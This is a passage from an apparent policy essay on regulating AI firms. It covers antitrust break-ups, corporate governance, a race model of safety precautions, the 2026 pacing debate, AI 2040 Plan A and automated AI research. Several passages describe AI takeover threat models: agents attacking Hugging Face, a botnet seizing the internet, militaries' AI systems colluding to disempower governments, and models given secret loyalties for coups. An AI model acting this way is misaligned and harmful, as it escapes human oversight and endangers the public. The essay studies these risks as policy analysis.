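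A market can be competitive enough to keep prices down and still leave one firm with dangerous power. A six-month lead may not let a developer overcharge customers for long, but it could matter a great deal if the developer used its model to break into computer systems or speed up its own research.

Neither side of the dispute gives much reason to think that separating AI firms would reduce risk by slowing progress. If Goldstein and Salib are right, competitors will reproduce a dangerous ability within months, however the leading firm is organised. If cloud companies are holding their competitors back, separating them could set off a burst of innovation like the one in telecommunications. Goldstein and Salib do object that antimonopoly rules, especially controls on price and quality, could slow innovation by removing the temporary profits that reward it. Someone who wanted slower progress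 might count that as a benefit.

### What the banking precedent supports

Congress repealed part of Glass-Steagall in 1999, and the Vanderbilt paper notes that "some claim" the original law would have prevented the 2008 financial crisis or made it milder. The evidence for this is weak. The repeal let commercial and investment banks belong to the same group, but many of the firms at the centre of the crisis were not such groups, and the original law would have allowed them. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* describes the rescues of Bear Stearns, an investment bank, then the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and then the insurer AIG. Lehman Brothers, whose bankruptcy turned the crisis into a panic, was also an investment bank.

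Citigroup is the best example for supporters of separation. It was created by a 1998 merger that needed the repeal of the Glass-Steagall Act to become permanent, and it took $45 billion in government capital during the financial crisis. Supporters also argue that the repeal helped banks grow too big to fail. But the repeal also made it easier for JPMorgan Chase to take over Bear Stearns and for Bank of America to take over Merrill Lynch, which may have limited the damage.

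These cases suggest the repeal was not the main cause, but they can't show that it had no effect. Regulators and courts had been weakening the separation for decades before 1999, so economists can't clearly compare the periods before and after the repeal, as they can for Bell. The Open Markets Institute blames reckless mortgage lending, hidden debt and lightly regulated lenders outside the banking system more than the repeal.

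Capital requirements deal with the danger more directly. They make a bank fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, so that shareholders absorb the first losses. If a bank with $100 of assets has $97 of debt and $3 of capital, a 4% fall in the value of its assets leaves it with $96, less than it owes. With $10 of capital and $90 of debt, it would stay solvent. Splitting the bank with $3 of capital into two, each with 3% capital, would not help if both held the same bad assets.

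Separating a careless AI developer from its cloud supplier would similarly leave the developer's safeguards as weak as before. The nearest equivalent to a capital requirement is a rule that demands stronger safeguards as models become more capable. The comparison is imperfect because regulators can measure a bank's capital far more easily than they can judge whether a safeguard will work. Capital also pays for losses after they happen, but no reserve could make up for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

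Even the financial case for a new Glass-Steagall is disputed. The Vanderbilt paper warns that an AI crash could spread through the economy as the housing crisis did. The Open Markets Institute, which is also hostile to the big technology companies, argues that these companies are unlike banks and that their collapse would carry less risk of contagion.

### Nonprofits, public benefit duties and trusts

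Lawmakers or founders can also change who controls a firm without breaking it up. OpenAI tried this in 2019 by putting a for-profit company under a nonprofit's control. The nonprofit's board had a duty to pursue OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit humanity, even if investors lost money.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its cloud supplier, offered to hire him and any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The directors' legal control gave them little power in practice once the staff could move to a company with plenty of computing power.

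In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit kept about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, a safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model. But the nonprofit's directors could face the same pressure as in 2023 if they used this power.

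A public benefit duty is weak by itself. It lets directors put safety ahead of profit but rarely requires them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and they usually need to hold at least 2% of the shares.

Anthropic has the same legal form and also a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic designed the trust to choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. But when it announced the trust in 2023, Anthropic said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trust has apparently not yet faced an open conflict like the one at OpenAI.

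Separation could make such boards harder to overrule. If the law had barred cloud companies from developing models in 2023, Microsoft could not have offered OpenAI's staff jobs in a new AI laboratory. The staff might still have joined another developer or started their own, but they would have had to find money and computing power first, and the board would have had more time to make its case.

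## Is the world safer with few AI developers or many?

OpenAI's staff could overrule their board in 2023 partly because another company was ready to hire them. Competitors can weaken a developer's safeguards in this way, but they also limit how much power any one developer can gain. Rules about firms affect this balance by changing the number of leading developers. A cap on the size of AI companies, for example, would probably produce more developers of similar strength. That would make a catastrophe less likely only if unchecked power is a bigger danger than careless competition.

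### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

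A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, the teams usually differ so much in ability that a weaker one can't win by cutting precautions.

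Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest version, the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to a rival, so the expected gain is ε × se/µ. The cost is an extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. The gain equals the cost when

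s = µ/(en)

The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least as large as en, every team chooses total safety and the risk is zero. With e and µ both set to 1, the formulas for the three versions of the model give these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
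| 3 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 91% |

The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody has measured µ or e for real companies. What matters is the direction of the change.

Adding teams raises the danger because each team becomes less likely to win. A team that probably won't win is also unlikely to cause the disaster, so it has less to lose by cutting precautions, yet doing so still improves its chance of winning by as much as before. The first few rivals add the most risk. In the simplest version of the model, going from two teams to three raises the risk from 50% to 67%, while going from five to six raises it only from 80% to 83%.

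Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger too, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When every team knows every capability, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. Suppose e is 1, so that a team considers a disaster no worse than losing, and the leader's capability is 0.2 above that of its closest rival. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, the rival could overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.1, even though the rival's AI would then probably cause a disaster. The leader therefore cuts its safety level to 0.2, where the rival can't overtake it even by taking no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 80%, compared with 50% if the lead were 0.5.

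This counts against some structural restrictions. Equal-access rules for cloud computing would help followers catch up with the leader. A limit on firm size would probably increase the number of teams and make them more alike. If two developers with µ at 1.5 became five with µ at 1, the risk would rise from 25% to 80%, assuming that e is 1 and no team knows its own or any other team's capability. A size limit so strict that no firm could afford a dangerous training run could avoid this, but it would then work as a capability limit.

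### What the result depends on

In the same model, having more teams can also reduce the risk. Suppose each team knows only its own capability, capability matters far more than risk-taking (µ = 6), and e is 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. But Armstrong and colleagues think dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, because the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities. Engineers would still remember much of this after a court-ordered break-up.

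Reducing enmity can help more than reducing the number of teams. With five teams, µ at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, halving enmity (e) lowers the risk from 80% to 60%, while removing two teams lowers it only to 67%. Commercial rivals probably feel less enmity toward each other than rival governments do. Google would presumably prefer a safe AI from OpenAI to a catastrophe, whereas American and Chinese leaders might see little difference between a catastrophe and the other side's victory.

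The model also assumes that the race has a single winner. Real developers release one AI system after another, and a company that comes second can still earn billions and take the lead a few months later. This gives developers less reason to take risks. The model would fit better if the first company to automate AI research could gain a permanent lead.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, challenges another assumption, that precautions only slow a team down. He argues that they can also help a company compete, which he calls a "race to the top". When new recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that when a few of them do, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. If he is right, more developers could mean more pressure to be careful. However, the evidence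 is his own account, and he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. Amodei admits this tension in the strategy. He thinks leading gives a company more influence over others' safety practices but also speeds up the field.

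In all three versions of the model, the most capable team wins no matter how many teams compete, so cutting precautions doesn't change the winner. If a rule held every team to total safety, the same team would win without any risk of disaster. The rule, if everyone obeyed it, would therefore do more good than any change in the number of developers. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams on friendlier terms might agree to one. A capability limit with effective safeguards is one way to attempt such a rule, although real regulators can't observe a developer's safety level directly.

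### The case for many developers

The race model treats any successful AI as harmless, whoever owns it. Even a company's use of a perfectly obedient AI to seize control of a country would count as a success. The model therefore leaves out the danger of concentrated power, which is greatest when one developer is far ahead.

Rivals with similar models can check a dominant developer's power. Customers and governments can switch to a rival, and other companies can test the developer's claims or use their own AI to defend against its systems. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. These checks work best when rivals are close behind the leader, but in the race model the leader also has the most reason to cut precautions then.

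Several developers may also try different approaches to safety. If one method of training AI to follow human intentions fails, a company using another method might avoid the problem. But developers hire from the same pool of researchers and copy each other's techniques, so they may share weaknesses. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Amodei (2026) noted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

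The value of spreading AI development across several firms depends on how many of them must fail before a catastrophe happens. Suppose each developer has an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model. If a single release is enough, the risk with five developers is

1 − 0.9^5 = 41%

If a catastrophe requires all five to fail, because any safe model could contain the others, the risk is

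0.1^5 = 0.001%

Misuse is closer to the first case. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs only one careless developer, so each additional developer adds risk. The second case fits a failure that other companies' AI could stop, such as a cyberattack by a single rogue system. Even then, adding developers can bring the risk close to zero only if their failures are independent. If there is a 2% chance that all of them share the same dangerous flaw, the risk can't fall below 2%, however many there are.

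Having more AI developers helps most against concentration of power, but it probably makes misuse more likely. Its effect on the risk of losing control of AI depends on whether competition makes developers careless and whether one company's AI can contain another's.

### How a capability limit changes the number of developers

A capability limit can protect the leading developers or help others catch up, depending on its design. Suppose one developer is six months behind the leader. If a government banned all new training, that developer would stay behind while the ban lasted. If the government instead capped capabilities at the leader's current level, the follower could reach the cap in about six months, and others would probably reach it later. If it halved everyone's rate of progress, the follower would need a year to reach the leader's current level, and the leader would still be ahead.

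The effect of a limit that rises as safeguards improve is harder to predict. Large companies can hire more safety researchers and pay for more tests, so they might get permission to advance first. But the limit would still slow the leader, which would give followers time to catch up if the rule let them train models up to the current limit without the same expensive approvals.

If the ceiling stays fixed, more developers should reach it each year as training gets cheaper. At 3x a year, the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress discussed earlier, matching a $500 million training run would cost about $56 million two years later. Regulators would need to choose a ceiling that is safe even when dozens of companies reach it, including careless ones. If the ceiling covered only models released to the public, the leader could also keep an advantage by using more capable models internally.

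### The dispute over pacing

This question became a public dispute on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. His other reason was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

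Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make each model safe and having outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Training would continue. In 2023, he thought a pause made little sense because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had then. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The evaluators matter most for the race problem, because a company is more likely to slow down if it can verify that its rivals are slowing down too.

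High-ranking employees of several leading AI companies had already called in July for a slowdown. In a statement, apparently the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, they described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably to Amodei's essay on the day he published it.

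Smaller companies were less enthusiastic about slowing down. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, estimated that the institute's model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* reports his view that whoever had the strongest model in an industry-wide freeze would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a private slowdown would lock in the few companies with the most computing power, money and customers.

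Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, made a similar argument. He told NPR that when powerful companies take control of a market, smaller rivals can no longer compete on quality and must sell themselves to a larger company or go out of business.

These objections are strongest against a freeze, which Amodei did not propose. But a common slowdown could also preserve the leaders' advantage. Amodei presented this as a benefit, writing that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead. Those terms make leaders more likely to accept a slowdown but give followers more reason to oppose it. A ceiling that let followers catch up would answer much of the smaller firms' complaint, but the leaders would have to give up their advantage.

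The technology writer Cory Doctorow thinks commercial advantage is the real aim. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) argues that customers can easily switch chatbots, so each company has to keep spending heavily on new models or lose them. The companies could escape this by agreeing not to compete, but antitrust law forbids that, and Chinese companies would still offer cheap open-weight models. Doctorow suggests that fear of superintelligence could help the American companies get government permission to cooperate and protection from Chinese competition.

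He identifies a motive for the companies but doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. A company could sincerely fear its own technology and also profit from a slowdown. The form of the limit also matters because customers can switch companies at little cost. If followers could reach the same ceiling as the leaders, customers could move to whichever company charged least, and the leaders' profits would probably fall. A freeze would protect those profits much better.

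Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and thinks regulation can change them. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, because Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, reports that Amodei has called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective way to pace development. It predicts that this regulation would also favour Anthropic, because new companies would struggle to afford to comply. A law could reduce this burden by exempting small developers, as the state laws in California, New York and Illinois largely do.

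Chinese state media objected to China's exclusion. *China Daily* compared the proposed agreement to a club that writes its rules before saying who is invited, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Amodei wants an agreement with China eventually. According to NPR, he wrote that it would need either "ironclad verifiability" or terms limited enough that cheating would not pose a military threat to a country's survival.

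### The antitrust suit

Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on 18 September. They want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, mainly through Amodei's essay and the replies to it on 12 September. They argue that an agreement to progress more slowly than competition would require makes their subscriptions less valuable.

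The plaintiffs' complaint is about a private agreement between competitors. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, Huamani reports. Nor do they object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Antitrust law makes voluntary capability limits difficult. The race model shows why competitors might need to agree before any of them can safely slow down, but US courts are suspicious of such agreements because competitors can use them to raise prices or offer worse products. A safety motive may not be a good defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that the ban protected public safety.

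The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Several chief executives publicly praising the same essay is weaker evidence than a shared schedule for delaying models would be. Amodei had anticipated the problem, writing that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Tom's Hardware, Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation.

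SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and take its dispute to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to let the company separate itself. That decision concerned SpaceXAI's place in the case, and the class action was still only a proposal.

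A limit set by Congress would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since companies would be obeying a statute rather than a private agreement. It could also cover developers that refused to cooperate. But President Trump has dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax and said that only China would be happy about a slowdown. Companies that coordinate before the law changes therefore face some legal risk, even if their reasons are sincere.

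### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a research group, proposes a limit that would slow the leading developers while letting others catch up. Its scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when companies would otherwise have built it in 2030.

Under the plan, governments could see how everyone used AI computing power. The United States and China could each destroy the other's AI chips, but would lose their own in return. This threat, which the plan calls mutually assured compute destruction, is meant to stop either country from breaking the agreement. An international body called the Consortium would approve AI systems for release and keep publicly released models bad at AI research, so that outsiders couldn't use them to speed up progress.

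Developers would have to make their research public. If a Chinese company found a way for AI to keep learning on the job, for example, companies and nonprofits around the world would soon know about it. Regulators could then debate a ban before the method came into wide use. In the scenario, they disagree, and the US and Chinese presidents eventually settle the matter by bargaining.

Together, the limit and the publicity should help followers, because the leaders can't advance beyond what the agreement allows and everyone else can learn from their methods. In the discussion below a critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of the scenario's authors defended the plan on these grounds, arguing that it would put more companies in more countries at the frontier and show the public more of how they train and regulate AI. Both changes should make it harder for companies and governments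 to abuse their power.

In the terms of the race model, Plan A accepts more teams and more information in return for a rule that stops teams from cutting precautions. That is a reasonable trade while the rule holds. If the agreement collapsed, the world would have many evenly matched developers that knew a lot about each other's capabilities, which are the conditions where danger is usually greatest in the model. One reader understood the scenario to assume that the agreement would eventually fail, and that its main purpose was to give alignment research time to get ahead first.

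The critical essay's main objection is that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements. The plan bans training practices that most countries consider unsafe, with each country's vote weighted by its bargaining power. If the United States and China disagreed, they could only argue and threaten, short of destroying each other's chips. The essay argues that neither would want to put its economy at a rival's mercy on those terms. The scenario's author replied that the plan would still be better than the present situation, and invited critics to suggest a better way to make decisions.

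The threat to destroy chips may also be less stable than nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, but a country would have to rely on experts who disagree with each other to tell it that a rival's AI had become dangerous. The essay's author later commented that a country less dependent on AI chips might deliberately start the destruction because its rival would lose more.

China may also have little reason to join. The scenario assumes that the United States will be well ahead and that China will fear being left powerless. *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and argues that this would probably not persuade Chinese leaders to accept such an invasive agreement. The scenario's author conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but said the United States would then have more reason to do so.

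Other critics think the plan makes too much research public. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that open research would probably lead someone to an algorithm efficient enough to create superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI knowledge. Others replied that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that most such progress depends on large amounts of computing power. One of the plan's authors said that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but that stricter measures might be worth considering with enough political support.

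The safe level of openness therefore depends partly on whether researchers need huge experiments to find better algorithms. If a small group could find a successor to the transformer with a few chips, publishing every advance would help that group.

### Power gained by the state

Enforcing a capability limit gives governments power over the industry, even if the limit makes AI less powerful. Officials decide which models may exist and who gets an exception. In 2026, the Trump administration was already blocking some releases without publishing its criteria. A government could use the same authority to favour friendly companies or keep an advanced model for itself.

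Surveillance is the most serious worry about Plan A. Its monitoring would give governments physical access, in readable form, to most of what people and businesses send to AI systems. Some private use would remain, because the plan allows a limited number of chips to process requests without storing them. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan would allow up to 100,000 H100-class chips to run with full privacy, 100 million with partial privacy and 100 billion with none. If the world reached all three limits, about one chip in a million would offer full privacy.

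The essay points out that people in the scenario use AI for business plans, engineering and political campaigns, so a government that could read all their exchanges with it would know almost everything about its opponents. The plan has elaborate measures to keep countries in the agreement, but few to stop them from dropping the privacy rules.

The scenario's author replied that the plan would still work fairly well with much more private computing and without its ban on new advanced open-weight models. The author also thought surveillance would probably be worse in most alternatives, where fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about it. This comparison is fair if the alternative is an uncontrolled race that one government wins, but less convincing if the alternative is a set of narrower limits. For example, inspectors under Scher and colleagues'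 draft treaty would need to know whether a data centre was training a new model or running an existing one, which doesn't necessarily require reading what users write.

A commenter on the essay objected more broadly that any plan to control AI without concentrating power has a similar version that gives more power to the governments and companies carrying it out. They would have every reason to choose that version, and nobody outside the agreement could easily stop them. The commenter thought only "Plan S" could avoid this. Under that much stricter plan, governments would stop AI development for decades. But enforcing a long ban would also require strong powers, which governments could misuse even if nobody had advanced AI.

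Legislators can reduce the danger by publishing the criteria for approving models, letting developers appeal to courts, and requiring a judge's approval before inspectors read private messages. Inspectors' abuses would also be harder to hide if the inspectors came from rival countries, though they might share an interest in hiding some. Most importantly, the limit has to apply to governments, including their military and intelligence agencies. Otherwise, the most capable models would belong to the organisations that citizens find hardest to inspect.

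## What would limits on what firms do with their own models achieve?

Citizens can't easily see what AI companies do with their best models. A developer can use a new model inside the firm for months before selling it, or never sell it. Rules about a firm's activities can cover this internal deployment. A firm could comply with every rule on its ownership and size and still start using a dangerous model as soon as the model is trained. Activity rules are therefore the structural restrictions that address the danger most directly.

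Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March and plans to release it in September. In the meantime, thousands of copies could write code for the firm's own systems, look for better training methods or trade on financial markets. If the law required an audit only before release, as Senator Cantwell's framework would, nobody outside the firm would have to check the model until September, by which time it might have helped to build its successor.

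Keeping a model inside the firm makes misuse by outsiders less likely, unless someone steals it, but people can still lose control of it. Power can also build up inside the firm. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, warns that automated AI research could widen the gap between a leading company's internal and public models. The company might then gain great economic power, or a large advantage in hacking or persuasion. IFP calls these risks speculative but thinks policymakers should take them seriously.

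### How a three-month lead can grow

Automated AI research differs from the other internal uses because it can speed itself up:

1. A developer trains a model that can write software and run experiments.
2. Many copies of the model test ideas for better algorithms, training data and tools.
3. Researchers use the best results to train a new model sooner than they could have alone.
4. The new model is better at research, so it shortens the work on the next one.

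This loop accelerates only if AI speeds up research by more than each new improvement adds to the work. Suppose a new model takes 12 months to develop, and the next one needs 1.5 times as much research. If the new model doubles the speed of research, its successor takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months. At the same rates, the one after that takes less than seven. But if each new model makes research only 1.2 times as fast, the successor takes 15 months, and the loop slows down. Limited computing power can also slow the loop, since large experiments take time to run even when AI designs them.

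An accelerating loop makes a lead more valuable. Suppose two developers each double their speed every three months, but one is always three months behind the other. The table measures their progress in months of work at the original speed.

| Time since the leader started | Leader's speed over the last three months | Leader's total progress | Follower's total progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
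| 3 months | 1x | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 months | 2x | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 9 months | 4x | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| 12 months | 8x | 45 | 21 | 24 |

The follower is still three months behind, but the leader now makes what used to be two years of progress in that time. These speeds are hypothetical, and they rise much faster than any that researchers have measured. If speed doubled once and then held steady, the gap would stop growing at six months of progress at the original speed. A follower could also catch up by distilling the leader's models, unless the leader kept the best ones to itself.

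### How much of the research AI does now

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. According to The Decoder, the company said in June 2026 that the length of tasks AI systems can reliably do alone was doubling about every four months, instead of every seven. Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, could handle tasks of about 12 hours. Claude was also writing most of the company's code.

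AI systems have also done well at some open-ended research. IFP describes a project on an unsolved AI safety problem in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%, each in five to seven days. But a good result on one project doesn't show how much faster the whole company is working.

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tried to measure that by having staff work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. If both central estimates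 are right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its earlier speed without AI's help.

METR's main evidence was Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, on which progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. That estimate falls to 1.4 times when models from all developers are included, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of method, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

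AI development is not yet fully automated. Anthropic's staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI's assistance, not through fully autonomous work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. IFP adds that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August. Even full automation might only maintain the present rate of progress if useful data runs short or gains in mathematics and coding don't carry over to tasks whose answers are harder to check.

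METR found no major obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi takes the report to mean that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without humans, may be less than a year away. He calls this a naive extrapolation, and it relies heavily on one company's recent speed-up. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, while a simple METR forecast predicts that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

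Legislators may have little time under the shorter estimates. In Illinois, the duty to publish a safety framework starts about 18 months after the law was signed. If Congress passed a law with the same delay in January 2027, it would take effect in mid-2028.

### What a leading firm could do with its lead

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that the leading AI company could gain more power than any company should have. She starts from the idea that people will increasingly need AI for protection from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software companies already use AI to find and fix security flaws before attackers exploit them. Auditors may need it to spot AI-run fraud, and governments may need AI surveillance and police drones to stop assassinations by drone. Eventually, every country's armed forces would depend on AI to defend against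 other countries' forces.

This would be dangerous if the AI systems were misaligned. Cotra suggests the systems running the American and Chinese armed forces might cooperate to disempower both governments. But she thinks the situation would be precarious even if every system did what its developer wanted.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another in AI ability for the last couple of years. Cotra expects that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in ability, as in the table above. Other companies' AI might then be useless as a defence against the leader's, so if Anthropic were ahead, people might have to rely on Claude itself for protection against it.

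She describes two ways the leading company could use this position. It could sell AI to the police and the military while training it to be loyal to the company or its chief executive, so that the government would in effect be run by double agents. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. Both depend on how fast AI improves once it can do AI research, because slow improvement would give competitors and governments time to respond.

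An obvious answer is to keep several companies at the same level, so that each can check the others. Cotra sees two problems with this. A closer race gives each company less time to work on alignment and control, and no government could easily keep the companies level anyway. She proposes two requirements instead:

- A company would have to let anyone buy any model that it uses internally.
- A company would have to train its models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them differently.

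An outside body would have to verify that companies complied with both.

Training models to obey the law would address hidden loyalty most directly, but it would give less protection against a government that could change the law. One reader of the essay thought it more likely that governments would partly or fully nationalise AI companies, giving the executive branch great influence over what the models were trained to do. Another reader asked whether it would be better to stop AI from matching human researchers at all. This capability limit would avoid the choice between a close race and a dominant leader for as long as it lasted.

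In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe how a small group could use AI to take over a country. In the past, anyone who seized power needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals could make a coup fail. AI that did their work would remove this check. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to abilities useful for a coup, such as hacking or military planning.

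A firm that deploys a model only internally has exclusive access to it. Automated research also makes secret loyalties more dangerous, because a model could pass its loyalty on to the models it helps to build while few people check the work. But a head of state, and not just a company's leaders, might attempt a coup by replacing soldiers with AI that obeyed only one person. A rule that bound companies but exempted the armed forces would therefore leave open one of the main routes to a coup.

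### Selling every model that the firm uses

Requiring companies to sell the models they use would reduce the advantage of secretly having a better one. If a developer had a model that could find flaws in the software running a power grid, the grid's operator could buy the same model and use it to fix those flaws. Independent researchers could also test the model instead of relying on the developer's description.

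Suppose a model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon. Before release, perhaps a few thousand employees could use it, and the firm could monitor them. Once the firm sold access to the public, millions of people could use it, including criminals, and a single failure of the safeguards might be enough for a catastrophe.

A developer could comply with the requirement by releasing the model early, which would make misuse more likely, or by waiting to use the model internally until it was safe to sell. Waiting would reduce the risks from both misuse and concentrated power. Competition would push developers towards early release, so the requirement would work much better alongside a mandatory safety test. Under both rules, a developer couldn't legally sell a model or use it for research until it passed the test.

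The law would also have to define what counts as the same model. A company might sell a version that refuses to look for software flaws while its employees use one that doesn't. If selling the restricted version satisfied the law, the company would keep exclusive use of the dangerous ability. Requiring it to sell the unrestricted version to everyone would put a hacking tool on the market.

A compromise would be to sell the unrestricted version only to vetted buyers, such as government agencies, security companies and rival developers. This would not meet Cotra's requirement, but it is closer to Davidson and colleagues' recommendation to share powerful capabilities among several independent groups. Officials or companies would still have to decide who could buy, and might favour their allies.

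Customers with equal access to a model would still not have equal computing power. The developer could run a million copies for its own research and sell most customers enough capacity for a hundred, or charge a price that few could pay. Selling a model that is good at AI research would also help every rival speed up. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan would avoid helping rivals in this way by keeping publicly released models bad at AI research. That restriction conflicts with Cotra's proposal unless developers stop using stronger research models themselves.

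### Slowing the research loop

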